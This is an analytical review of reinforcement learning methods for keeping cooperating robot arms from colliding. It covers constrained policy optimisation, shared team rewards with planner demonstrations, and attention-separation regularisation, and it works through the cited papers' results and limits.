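Choosing c means deciding how many successes one collision is worth, and few designers know that number. It may be easier to say that at most 5% of trials may contain a collision. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such a limit. It looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. If each trial costs 1 when it contains a collision and 0 when it doesn't, J_C is the collision rate.

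A common way to solve this uses a multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable collision penalty. The policy trains to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), and after each round the algorithm changes λ. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safe learning with several agents, gives the standard rule:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while collisions exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. Take a limit of 5%, η = 2 and a starting multiplier of zero, with invented collision rates:

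| Round | Collision rate | Calculation | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 + 2 × 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.50 + 2 × 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.80 + 2 × 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.90 − 2 × 0.02 | 0.86 |

Starting with a low penalty multiplier helps keep the policy from freezing. In the first rounds the policy performs poorly, but the penalty for collisions is small, so it keeps attempting the task. The penalty rises as the policy learns to avoid collisions. With a reward of 1, the final multiplier of 0.86 still makes an attempt worthwhile at any collision rate below 54%.

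The arm can still freeze if it learns too slowly. If the collision rate stayed at 30%, the multiplier would reach 2.5 after five rounds. An attempt would then be worthwhile only at collision rates below 29%, so the arm would do best to stand still. Without collisions, the multiplier would fall by 0.1 per round, and after two rounds an attempt would be worthwhile again, whereas a fixed penalty of 2.5 would keep the arm still.

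Setting the limit to zero removes this option, because the collision rate can't go below zero and so the multiplier can rise but never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which does not involve robot arms, uses a limit of zero and caps the multiplier. Different caps give different balances between safety and the agents' task, which is to cover an area. By setting the cap, the designer is again choosing a maximum penalty.

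The adjustment also lags behind the policy. As a policy gets better at its task, it can find faster and riskier ways of moving, and the multiplier responds only after the cost has risen. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) reports that, in a test with simulated walking robots, a newer multiplier method stayed under its cost limit early on, exceeded it between 700,000 and 900,000 steps, and then came back under it.

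With several robots, the algorithm also has to determine which robot's behaviour should change. If one arm waits in place and another drives into it, penalizing both equally teaches the waiting arm little. When updating the agents' policies, *SafeDiSTL* divides the shared cost across agents and time steps, but it uses the undivided cost to update the multiplier. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the cost limit between two four-legged robots that carry a load together, and gives each robot its own multiplier.

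### Constrained methods on robot arms

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents two methods for training several agents under constraints and tests them on simulated robot arms. Both methods update the agents one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the changes just made to the earlier agents.

The first method, MACPO, treats the limit as a hard condition on each update. It looks for the small change that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If the resulting policy still exceeds the limit, MACPO makes an update that only lowers the cost. The second method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses a multiplier and is simpler to compute. It makes a fixed number of small adjustments per update (five in these experiments), so it may not meet the limit exactly early in training.

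Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version never lowers the expected return from one update to the next and always keeps the expected cost within the limit, provided it starts from a safe policy. The proof rests on a bound:

new cost ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν · (total change in all policies),

with ν = 4γA / (1 − γ)², where A is the largest effect that a single action can have on the expected cost. For small enough changes the last term is negligible. However, with their discount factor of 0.99 and A = 1, ν is 39,600. The arm experiments allow each agent an average policy change of 0.001 per update, so even a single agent could add about 40 to the bound. The cost limit in the two-arm task is only 30. The practical methods therefore take far larger steps than the proof covers, and the evidence for them has to come from the experiments.

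The arm tasks come from Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues built. An agent often controls only part of an arm. In some versions of the lifting and stacking tasks, eight agents each control one actuator of the same robot. In the task closest to two cooperating arms, one arm holds a peg and the other holds a part with a hole. One version of this task has an agent for each seven-joint arm, and another has an agent for each of the 14 joints.

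On this two-arm task, both constrained methods reduced the safety cost almost to zero, while three unconstrained methods exceeded the limit by a wide margin. Neither constrained method earned more reward than HAPPO, the best unconstrained method, on any task, but they often matched or beat the weaker unconstrained methods.

But the safety cost in the two-arm task depends on the peg's position, not on contact between the arms. It is 1 for every step in which the peg passes −11 cm relative to the hole along one direction. The arms' elbows could collide throughout a trial without adding to it. A limit of 30 also permits at least 30 steps with the peg in the unsafe region in an average trial of 2,000 steps. In lifting and stacking, the safety cost is 1 for every step in which the gripper comes within 2 cm of the table.

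Later benchmarks use similar costs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a successor, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, that runs almost ten times as fast on the same server. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a task from that benchmark in which two robot hands turn two objects around each other, and the cost concerns how far one finger may move.

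Researchers have also tested constrained learning on physical robots. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization in Real Robot Control*, tested a multi-agent version in simulation and on real robots, and report a better balance of reward and safety than several earlier methods. They designed it to avoid tuning the safety limits by hand. *PPO-EAL* (2026) applies a newer multiplier method to a single arm, which reaches for target positions in simulation and assembles gears on hardware. Across its tasks, the constraints cover speed, position, torque and contact force.

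A robot can meet a safety limit in such tests because it barely moves, just as a frozen arm avoids collisions. In the walking experiments of *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, robots had to stay below a speed limit. After a million steps of training, MACPO met the limit on all three tasks and MAPPO-Lagrangian on two, but only with very low rewards, as would be expected of robots that could barely walk. After ten million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three limits with much higher rewards, while MACPO met only one.

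### What a limit on the average allows

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many trials, so it does not identify or stop any particular collision. If at most 5% of trials may contain a collision, a cell that runs 1,000 trials a day can have collisions in 50 of them and still meet the limit.

The collisions can also be concentrated in one kind of trial. Suppose the objects lie so that the arms' paths cross in 5% of trials, and the arms collide in all of those trials and no others. The policy meets the 5% limit exactly, but on a job where the paths always cross, it would cause a collision in every trial.

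A cost that counts steps in contact also counts one long scrape the same as many brief touches spread over many trials. If the algorithm discounts costs as it does rewards, late collisions hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 200 has a discounted cost of only 0.13, so a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost would permit such a collision in 37% of trials.

The algorithm also has to estimate the average from a sample. If the true collision rate were 0.1%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 3,000 trials, so a hundred trials without a collision are weak evidence that a policy meets a strict limit.

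A limit on the number of collisions does not require a minimum distance between the arms, as Hao points out. A policy can satisfy it by moving one arm within 1 mm of another in every training trial, and then fail when a gripper is slightly wider or an arm arrives slightly late. The designer can instead base the limit on distance, for example by counting every step in which the gap is below 8 cm. This would limit how much time the arms spend close together, although they could still spend all of that time in a single collision.

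## Shared rewards and demonstrations from a planner

In 2020, Ha and colleagues kept untrained arms from learning to stand still by combining a small collision penalty, a much larger reward that the arms can earn only as a team, and successful attempts from a conventional motion planner. They trained the policy with at most four simulated arms, but it also worked with ten. Researchers still use it as a baseline.

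### The team reward

Each arm has to bring its gripper to a target position and orientation, and all the arms run copies of the same policy. The rewards are:

- +1 for every arm when all of them have reached their targets
- +0.01 for an arm that has reached its own target
- −0.05 for an arm that collides

A trial ends at the first collision, when all the arms have reached their targets, or after 500 steps.

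The team reward gives an arm an incentive to make way for others. Suppose an arm has reached its target but is blocking its neighbour. If it earns the 0.01 for every step it spends at the target, as Ha and colleagues imply, moving aside for 20 steps loses it at most 0.2 and may earn it the team reward of 1. The arm also has no incentive to delay the others, because with a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the target forever would be worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, no more than receiving the team reward immediately.

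A collision also ends the trial, so a skilled team loses far more than 0.05. If the team had a 95% chance of finishing 20 steps later, each arm loses another 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.78. An untrained team loses little beyond the 0.05, so the effective penalty rises with skill without manual adjustment.

Even so, these rewards don't always favor the safest route. Discounted to the start of the trial, the team reward is worth 0.61 if it arrives after 50 steps and 0.55 if it arrives after 60. If a collision on the 50-step route would happen halfway, that route has the higher expected return as long as its collision risk is below about 9%. Where faster routes are riskier, the best policy under these rewards may therefore accept some collisions to save time.

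### Learning from failed attempts

Ha and colleagues generated a million training tasks, split evenly among tasks with one, two, three and four arms. They placed the arms' bases at random and chose collision-free start and target postures. Before training, a central planner called BiRRT took two days to prepare demonstrations. It grows one tree of collision-free postures from the start and another from the target until the two connect.

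Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a task, and the arms attempt it with the current policy.
2. The program stores every arm's experience in one replay buffer.
3. If the attempt failed, the program runs the planner's solution to the same task in the simulator and stores that too.
4. Soft actor-critic updates the shared policy from random batches of stored experience.

After a failure, the buffer contains both the failed attempt and a successful one at the same task. The critic can learn from them which movements lead to collisions and which lead to the team reward. Imitation alone provides too few examples of failure to learn accurately where collisions begin.

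When the arms succeed, the program adds no demonstration. As the policy improves, it therefore depends less on the planner and can find better routes than the planner did. Ha and colleagues therefore expect inefficient demonstrations to work as well, if they succeed, but did not test this with a worse planner.

The task also becomes harder during training. At first, a gripper only has to come within 10 cm and 0.2 radians of its target. The limits tighten in stages to 1 cm and 0.05 radians, and each new stage begins once the arms succeed in at least 70% of their last 100 attempts.

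The critic does not receive the other arms' actions, so old records can skew its estimates. The small replay buffer probably limits this problem, since its 50,000 records cover only a few dozen trials.

### A fixed-size input for any number of arms

The network that chooses the movements needs an input of fixed length, but the number of neighbours varies. Ha and colleagues describe each arm with a list of 107 numbers that give the positions and orientations of its base, gripper and target, as well as its joint angles and the positions of its links. The list also includes the values from the previous step for everything but the fixed base, so the network can work out how the arm is moving. Each arm receives its own list and one for every arm whose base is within 85 cm.

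A recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) processes these lists one at a time, starting with the furthest neighbour's and ending with the arm's own. It uses each list to update a memory of 256 numbers, so an extra neighbour adds an update but doesn't enlarge the memory. A small network then turns the final memory into an average and a spread for the movement of each of the six joints, and the policy draws the actual movement from that distribution.

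Sorting by distance is a workaround for the LSTM, whose output depends on the order of its inputs. Later systems use graph networks, which don't need ordered inputs.

The lists include the neighbours' targets, so in a factory the arms or a central computer would have to share where each arm is going. The 85 cm limit may also be too short. If each arm can reach 85 cm, two arms can touch when their bases are almost 170 cm apart, so an arm could collide with a neighbour missing from its input.

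### Success by team size and overlap

The test set had 30,000 new tasks, 3,000 for each team size from one to ten. The difficulty levels refer to workspace overlap.

| Arms | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | – | – | 98.8% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
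| 6 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| 7 | 92.4% | 90.1% | 89.4% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 90.9% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| 9 | 91.2% | 92.8% | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 90.4% | 88.1% | 90.5% |

Performance declined only slowly as teams grew beyond the four arms used in training. More overlap usually lowered success, most clearly with two arms, where the success rate was 8.3 percentage points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. The two-arm average of 94.3% implies that roughly 70–80% of those tasks were easy, so the overall figures mainly reflect easy tasks, at least for small teams.

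The policy could also follow targets moving at up to 15 cm per second, although it had trained only with stationary ones. BiRRT computes a whole path before the arms move, so the target may have moved by the time they arrive. The policy's advantage over BiRRT grew with target speed and team size. However, the overlap in these tests averaged only 18.5%, well within the easy range.

Ha and colleagues report success rates but not collision rates, so it is unknown how many of the failed trials ended in a collision.

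### Four arms filling a bin

In a more practical simulation, four arms stood at the corners of a square with 120 cm sides and put objects into a bin in the middle. The policy moved each arm to a point 10 cm short of its object, then from the object to the bin, and then back to its starting posture. A separate controller opened and closed the grippers. A run succeeded if all four arms delivered their objects without hitting each other or the ground.

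The arms succeeded in 78.3% of 500 runs. This excludes runs in which an arm hit the bin or knocked over an object, because the policy does not observe either. That figure is therefore too optimistic for a factory, where such accidents also matter.

The bases of the four arms were at least 120 cm apart, but the policy observes only arms within 85 cm. Unless Ha and colleagues used a longer range here, no arm received any information about the others, and the result would be weak evidence of how well the policy coordinates arms.

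A run took 6,272 steps on average, which Ha and colleagues give as 6.8 seconds. The network takes the same time just to compute 6,272 movements at 1.09 milliseconds each, so physical arms could take longer.

### Training without each part

Ha and colleagues also trained versions of the policy that each lacked one part of the method. The table shows their success rates. The last row gives the range across two versions, one with selfish rewards and one that received no information about the other arms.

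| Version | 1 arm | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.8% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| Imitation only | 40.3% | 68.5% | 64.5% | 85.2% |
| No demonstrations | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish rewards, or no sight of other arms | 13.9–22.4% | 0.1–2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Without demonstrations, the arms learned to avoid collisions by standing still, even though the collision penalty was not especially large. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.05, moving is worthwhile only when the arms succeed more than once for every 20 collisions. By the break-even rule, this would allow a collision risk of up to 95% if every attempt ended in success or a collision, but attempts here can also run out of time.

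Random movement would almost never succeed. If one gripper's position were spread evenly over a hemisphere of 85 cm radius and its orientation were also random, it would match its target about once in 700,000 steps, even with the loosest limits used in training. A trial lasts at most 500 steps, so fewer than one trial in 1,000 would succeed. Success would be rarer with several arms, because all of them have to be at their targets at once.

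The imitation-only version learned to copy the planner's movements and received no rewards. It did best with four arms, probably because each arm's movements served as examples, so the training data contained about four times as many examples from four-arm tasks as from one-arm tasks. Ha and colleagues suspect that it failed because the demonstrations included no failed attempts and because its small errors gradually took it into situations they didn't cover. The full method also finished tasks faster than this version, so learning from its own attempts seems to have improved both success and speed.

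In a separate experiment, Ha and colleagues started with a policy trained by imitation and continued with reinforcement learning, but without further demonstrations. The success rate was high at first but quickly fell to zero and did not recover, so a good starting policy was not enough on its own.

Ha and colleagues rejected a more frequent reward, such as one for each centimetre an arm's gripper moves closer to the target, because an arm with several links can easily get stuck. It may first have to move its gripper away from the target to get past a neighbour, and this reward would discourage that.

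With selfish rewards, an arm received 0.1 for reaching its own target and nothing when the whole team succeeded. The collision penalty stayed at 0.05, so an arm that reached its target and collided one step later still gained about 0.05. With the original reward of 0.01, it would have lost about 0.04. Ha and colleagues explain that a selfish reward causes many collisions if it is too large and makes the arms stand still if it is too small, but they do not say which happened at 0.1.

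A similar problem occurs in methods that do not learn. *Decoupled MPPI-Based Multi-Arm Motion Planning* (2026) reports that arms passing through the same area are likely to collide when the collision penalty is low, and that they swing back and forth between approaching their goals and avoiding each other when it is high. As a solution, it proposes giving arms priority according to distance.

The selfish arms' reward was also ten times smaller than the team reward, so it is hard to tell how much of their failure came from the lack of sharing. The smaller reward was probably part of the problem, because the selfish version succeeded in at most 22.4% of one-arm tasks, where there is no other arm to share a reward with.

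The version that received no information about other arms was still trained with the team reward. Ha and colleagues say that its attempts often led to collisions, so standing still earned more. This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that already knew how to reach its targets would have to collide 20 times per success before standing still earned more. In the two-arm test of Chen and colleagues, even a planner that ignored the other arm succeeded about twice as often as it collided. The arms more likely stopped moving early in training, when successes were still rare. Since this policy could not tell an empty workspace from a crowded one, it would have stood still in one-arm tasks too.

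### Later tests and remaining limits

Parimi and Williams tested the full method on new tasks with three to eight arms. They allowed position errors of up to 3 cm instead of 2 cm, but only 400 steps. The success rate fell from 96.5% with three arms to 90.7% with eight, close to the original results. In a four-arm bin task, the method succeeded in 71.4% of 100 trials.

They also trained the policy only on tasks with one or two arms. It then succeeded on 41.2% of tasks with three arms and 3.9% of tasks with four, even though it had trained for slightly more steps. Training with up to four arms, however, was enough for the policy to work with eight.

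Parimi and Williams's planner also learned only from one- and two-arm examples, but it succeeded in 97.5% of three-arm and 92.4% of eight-arm tasks. In the bin task, it succeeded in 89.0% of trials, more often than the full method of Ha and colleagues, and took fewer steps on average (5,390 compared with 6,018). However, its search for collision-free plans adds computing time. The policy trained with only one or two arms took the fewest steps, 4,479, but succeeded in 37.5% of trials.

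In a separate two-arm test by Chen and colleagues, the policy succeeded in 79% of trials and collided in 13%. The method does not guarantee that a trained policy will avoid collisions. It also relies on every arm having the same hardware and running the same policy, so it may not work when a neighbouring arm behaves differently.

Ha and colleagues did not test the policy on physical robots. They expect it to transfer well because industrial arms measure their joint angles accurately and the simulation includes the network's computing delay. They did not test how well it copes with other differences between simulation and reality, such as delays in receiving the neighbours' positions. Training took about 14 days on a computer with a 16-core processor and one graphics card, plus two days for the demonstrations.

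Ha and colleagues compared the policy's speed only with that of BiRRT and the imitation-only version. With ten arms, the policy needed about one-fifteenth of BiRRT's computing time, but this does not show which method moves the arms to their targets sooner. The researchers also did not compare path lengths or finish times under different collision penalties, so it is unclear how much time the arms lost by avoiding each other.

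## Training each arm to attend to a different object

Zhang and colleagues developed disentangled attention intrinsic regularisation (DAIR), which changes how each arm's network weighs the things around it, rather than changing the reward as a collision penalty does. They also tested a collision penalty on the same tasks, both alone and combined with DAIR, so their results allow a direct comparison.

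### From the scene to a movement

The door job has four things for the networks to keep track of: arm 1, arm 2, the block and the door. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangled Attention as Intrinsic Regularization for Bimanual Multi-Object Manipulation* (2021), describes how the policy of arm i turns them into a movement:

1. Small networks called encoders turn the state of each thing j into a list of 512 numbers, fᵢⱼ. An arm's state covers its joints and gripper. An object's state covers its position, orientation, speed and goal.
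2. The policy scores how relevant each thing is to arm i. The score is βᵢⱼ = (W_q fᵢᵢ) · (W_k fᵢⱼ) / √d, where W_q and W_k are learned matrices and d is the length of the two lists in the product.
3. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, αᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(βᵢₖ). The weights are positive and sum to one.
4. The policy adds up the encodings in proportion to their weights, vᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ.
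5. Another layer processes and rescales vᵢ. The policy adds the result to the arm's own encoding fᵢᵢ, and a final network turns the sum into a probability distribution over movements.

For example, if the block scores 1.95 higher than each of the other three things, it gets a weight of 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each.

Each arm has one encoder for itself, one for the other arm, and one that all objects share, so the same network can handle two blocks or eight. The critic has a similar structure, except that the arm's own encoder also receives the arm's action and the final output is a single number.

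### The cost of overlapping attention

The regularisation term multiplies the two arms' weights for each thing, adds up the products and squares the sum:

L = (Σₖ α₁ₖ α₂ₖ)²

Training then minimises the usual soft actor-critic loss plus 0.05 · L, for both the policy and the critic. The table lists the weights in the order arm 1, arm 2, block, door.

| Weights of arm 1 | Weights of arm 2 | Sum of products | L | 0.05 · L |
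|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.0013 |
| 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.0031 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.270 | 0.0135 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the first row, one arm attends mainly to the block and the other mainly to the door, and L is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.16. In the third row, both arms attend mainly to the block, and L is about ten times as large.

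The term adds at most 0.05 to the loss, which is small compared with the task reward. In the earlier example, receiving a reward of 1 after 40 steps instead of 20 lowered the return by 0.22. If having the arms attend to the same object raised the expected return by more than 0.05, they would still do so under the policy with the lowest loss. The term therefore mainly affects the choice between ways of dividing the work that earn about the same return.

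The attention term may matter more at the start of training, when the critic has seen few rewards and predicts much the same return for every action. It has a gradient from the first batch of data, whereas a penalty for contact has no effect until the first collision. Training was not very sensitive to the factor of 0.05, and values from 0.02 to 0.2 also worked.

The sum covers the arms as well as the objects. If arm 1 attends only to the block and arm 2 attends only to itself, L is zero even though arm 1 may be doing all the work, so the term does not rule out domination. If each arm puts half of its attention on arm 1, this adds 0.25 to the sum. Keeping track of a neighbour can therefore raise the loss, although an arm needs to know where its neighbour is to avoid hitting it.

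### Five simulated tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with two Fetch robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Besides the door job, in which the arms can push but not grasp, there were four other tasks:

- In Open Box and Place, a spring closes the sliding lid of a box, so one arm has to hold it open while the other puts a block inside.
- In Rearrangement, the arms push several blocks to separate targets.
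- In Stack Tower, they stack blocks at a given place.
- In Adjust Bar, they lift a heavy bar to a target height and angle by pressing on it from opposite sides with closed grippers.

The box and door tasks each have two versions of the reward. The sparse version gives 1 when the block is at its target. The informative version gives another 1 for opening the lid or door. Both arms always receive the same reward, and a trial lasts at most 100 steps. Each policy for these two tasks was trained on 10 million simulated steps.

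Zhang and colleagues used three baselines. The first was the same attention network without the added term. The second was soft actor-critic with an ordinary network without attention. The third was MADDPG, an older multi-agent method in which each arm has its own policy but the critics receive every arm's actions. They trained every method three times, each with a different random seed.

DAIR learned faster and succeeded more often than the baselines in most settings. Both attention networks did better with the sparse reward than with the informative one. Zhang and colleagues think the extra reward makes it easier for the arms to settle on a mediocre strategy, while the sparse reward leaves them freer to work out how to cooperate.

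### Effects on conflict and speed

For conflict, domination and finish steps, Zhang and colleagues compare DAIR only with the attention network that lacks the added term. This is the most useful comparison because the two differ only in that term. Each cell below gives the figure without the term, then the figure with it.

| Task and reward | Conflict rate (%) | Domination rate (%) | Finish steps |
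|---|---|---|---|
| Box, informative | 7.4 ± 0.8 → 4.0 ± 2.1 | 77.2 ± 2.9 → 53.4 ± 0.5 | 33.6 ± 5.5 → 21.3 ± 3.2 |
| Box, sparse | 6.7 ± 5.0 → 3.6 ± 2.3 | 74.5 ± 2.8 → 62.6 ± 6.4 | 39.2 ± 9.8 → 40.0 ± 11.4 |
| Door, informative | 35.3 ± 19.0 → 23.3 ± 16.6 | 83.7 ± 4.8 → 76.5 ± 5.5 | 23.0 ± 4.4 → 22.8 ± 5.7 |
| Door, sparse | 44.1 ± 15.1 → 18.7 ± 11.7 | 68.8 ± 6.7 → 66.9 ± 7.0 | 30.3 ± 8.0 → 23.3 ± 6.6 |

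Conflict fell by 34% to 58% across the four settings. Assuming the conflict rate is the same in successful trials as in others, the grippers in the sparse door task were too close for about 13 steps of a typical successful trial without the term and about 4 with it.

The evidence for each setting on its own is weak. If the spreads are standard deviations over the three runs, none of the four reductions in conflict is significant at the 5% level in a t-test. By the same test, the drop in finish steps is significant on the informative box task but not on the sparse door task, where it was 7 steps. Finish steps hardly changed in the other two settings.

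Still, the lower conflict does not appear to have slowed the arms. Average conflict and the average number of steps to finish both fell in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the sparse box task, the average number of steps rose by 0.8, which is small compared with a spread of about 10.

The two clear gains in speed may have different causes. On the informative box task, one arm did 77% of the handling without the term, and adding the term made the split almost even. The time saved there probably came from giving the other arm more of the work. On the sparse door task, the split barely changed but conflict more than halved, so the arms may have finished sooner because they interrupted each other less. The earlier version of the paper reports about the same success on the door task with and without the term, so the gain in speed there is unlikely to come from leaving hard trials unfinished.

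### Comparing the term with a collision penalty

Zhang and colleagues then trained both networks again, subtracting 1 from the reward when the grippers collided. The next table lists the resulting conflict rates with the earlier ones. The last column gives a calculated rate for the combination, assuming the term and the penalty each remove the same share of conflict together as they do alone.

| Task and reward | Neither | Attention term | Penalty | Both | Both, if independent |
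|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, informative | 7.4% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Box, sparse | 6.7% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Door, informative | 35.3% | 23.3% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Door, sparse | 44.1% | 18.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 5.2% |

On the door task, where conflict was worst, the plain penalty removed 85% of the conflict with the informative reward and 72% with the sparse one, while the attention term removed 34% and 58%. On the box task with the sparse reward, the two did equally well. With the informative reward, the penalty did not help on the box task. Average conflict rose from 7.4% to 10.4%, although a spread of 5.6 points makes that rise uncertain.

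Using the term and the penalty together gave the lowest conflict rate in every setting, and the measured rates are close to the calculated ones in three of the four. This suggests that the two reduce conflict in different ways, since otherwise adding the second would reduce it little further. The term lowered conflict in all eight comparisons, four with the penalty and four without. If it had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times, so the evidence that the term reduces conflict is much stronger than the evidence for how much it does.

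The penalty also made training more predictable. On the informative door task, the spread between runs fell from 19.0 points to 1.2.

The penalty for contact also reduced near approaches, which the conflict rate includes. This is probably because soft actor-critic keeps some randomness in the arms' movements during training. When the grippers are close, a random movement often makes them touch, so the critic learns to give such positions a lower value.

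Zhang and colleagues report only the conflict rate for the runs with a penalty, not success rates, domination rates or finish steps. The low conflict on the door task could come from skilful timing, from one arm waiting far away until the other has finished, or from trials in which the arms do very little. The penalty is only as large as the reward for success, so the arms are less likely to freeze completely than with a large penalty. But the results don't establish whether reducing conflict with the penalty sacrificed more or less efficiency than doing so with the attention term.

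Zhang and colleagues object that the penalty is unrealistic because the robots would have to collide to learn from it. This is a good objection when training physical arms, but it is much weaker in a simulator, where collisions do no damage and where they did all their training. Their own method doesn't prevent collisions during training either. An untrained policy moves the arms more or less at random, whatever its attention weights are, and the added term doesn't stop movements that would cause a collision. A penalty that applies before contact, such as the potential field in Hao's single-arm tests, would also partly answer the objection.

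Later researchers have kept using penalties. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Morphologically Symmetric Reinforcement Learning for Ambidextrous Bimanual Manipulation*, trained arms with multi-fingered hands in simulation and moved the policies to real hardware. They added collision and energy penalties only after the success rate had passed a threshold, so that the policy would keep exploring early on. This staged training also varied the objects' positions and physical properties. Removing the staged training entirely greatly reduced success on the real robot, but that test does not show how much of the drop came from losing the penalties and how much from losing the variation.

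### More blocks than in training

For the stacking and rearranging tasks, Zhang and colleagues began training with one block and later added a second and a third. They also tested the policies with more blocks than they used in training. The table gives success rates without and with the attention term.

| Blocks in training → test | Stacking, without | Stacking, with | Rearranging, without | Rearranging, with |
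|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| 2 → 2 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 90.7% | 98.9% |
| 3 → 3 | 42.0% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 89.0% |
| 2 → 3 | 41.3% | 53.3% | 46.5% | 74.3% |
| 3 → 4 | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 64.3% |
| 2 → 4 | 0% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 53.0% |
| 3 → 8 | – | – | 0% | 33.3% |

In the 2 → 4 stacking test, the arms had to build two towers of two blocks each. The baselines without attention take a fixed number of inputs, so they could not train in the same stages. Zhang and colleagues trained them on three blocks from the start, but the baselines never succeeded.

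The 33.3% success rate with eight blocks is better than it looks, because every block has to reach its target. If the blocks succeed or fail independently, the rate per block is 87%, compared with 96% for three blocks and 90% for four. Without the term, the rate per block drops from 87% with three blocks to 43% with four, so the plain attention network had apparently learned something that works only for the number of blocks it trained on.

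These gains are larger and more consistent than the gains in speed, but it is unclear whether keeping the arms apart contributes to them, because Zhang and colleagues did not publish conflict rates for these tasks. They tentatively suggest that the term acts like other forms of regularisation, which help a network avoid fitting one stage of training too closely. If so, a term unrelated to the other arm might help just as much. Testing such a term would have shown how much of the benefit comes from dividing the objects between the arms.

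### Whether separate attention keeps arms apart

The direct evidence that each arm attends to the object it is working on is a set of pictures. In one trial of the door job, the pushing arm puts a high attention weight on the block and the other arm puts one on the door. A trial of the box job shows the same pattern with the block and the lid. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happens, or whether the arms conflict when their attention overlaps.

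Better evidence comes from *Efficient Bimanual Handover and Rearrangement via Symmetry-Aware Actor-Critic Learning*, which shares three authors with DAIR. Li, Pan and colleagues trained two arms on separate tables to move up to eight blocks. Some blocks had targets on the same table, and the arms had to pass others across the gap. The researchers then masked the trained policy's attention so that the arms would not begin any handover before finishing the blocks that stayed on their own tables, and the arms changed their order of work accordingly. At least in this network, controlling attention determined which sub-task the arms carried out.

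The forced order was slower when the job was mixed, as the average lengths of 100 successful trials show.

| Handovers among eight blocks | Free order | Handovers last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 steps | 50 steps |
| 1 | 75 steps | 123 steps |
| 4 | 136 steps | 203 steps |
| 8 | 189 steps | 194 steps |

With a single handover, the task took 64% longer when the order was forced. Doing sub-tasks at different times may be a simple way to keep arms out of each other's space, but it can lose much of the benefit of having two arms.

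The DAIR term penalizes the arms for both giving an object a high weight, but it doesn't hide the object from either arm, as a mask would. An arm with a weight of 0.1 on the block still receives information about it, which the other layers of the network can amplify, so the arm could reach for the block anyway.

Attending to different objects also doesn't guarantee that the arms stay apart. In the rearranging task, the blocks start within 20 cm of the centre of the table. If their positions are spread evenly over that circle, two blocks will be less than 10 cm apart about 20% of the time. Two arms reaching for those blocks at the same moment would bring their grippers close together, however low L is.

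The layout seems to have strongly affected the results. With the term, conflict was about 4% on the box task but still 19–23% on the door task, where the arms have to come close even when each attends to its own object. This may also be why the collision penalty had such a large advantage on the door task.

Attention can be tied more closely to geometry if it covers regions of space instead of a list of objects. *AnyBimanual* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the workspace into small cubes called voxels. For each arm, a network produces a soft mask that emphasises some voxels, and training encourages the two masks to differ. This is meant to make each arm's view resemble a scene with only one arm, so that the system can reuse policies from single-arm robots. The policies learn by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

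The loss that separates the masks is minus their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence would be 1.17 for the weights in the first row of the earlier table, and 4.39 if each arm put a weight of 0.97 on a different object and 0.01 on each of the others. The same change would reduce the DAIR term from 0.026 to 0.0004. The DAIR term therefore gives almost no incentive for further separation once the arms attend mostly to different objects, whereas the divergence continues to reward it.

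Across 12 simulated tasks, the masks raised average success from 16.75% to 19.75%. When the policy also had a module that combines previously learned skills, the masks raised average success from 25.67% to 32.00%. In 65 trials across nine kinds of real-world task, the complete method succeeded 84.62% of the time. These figures support the idea that separate attention makes two-arm tasks easier to learn. Lu and colleagues measured success, not collisions, so their results provide no evidence about safety.

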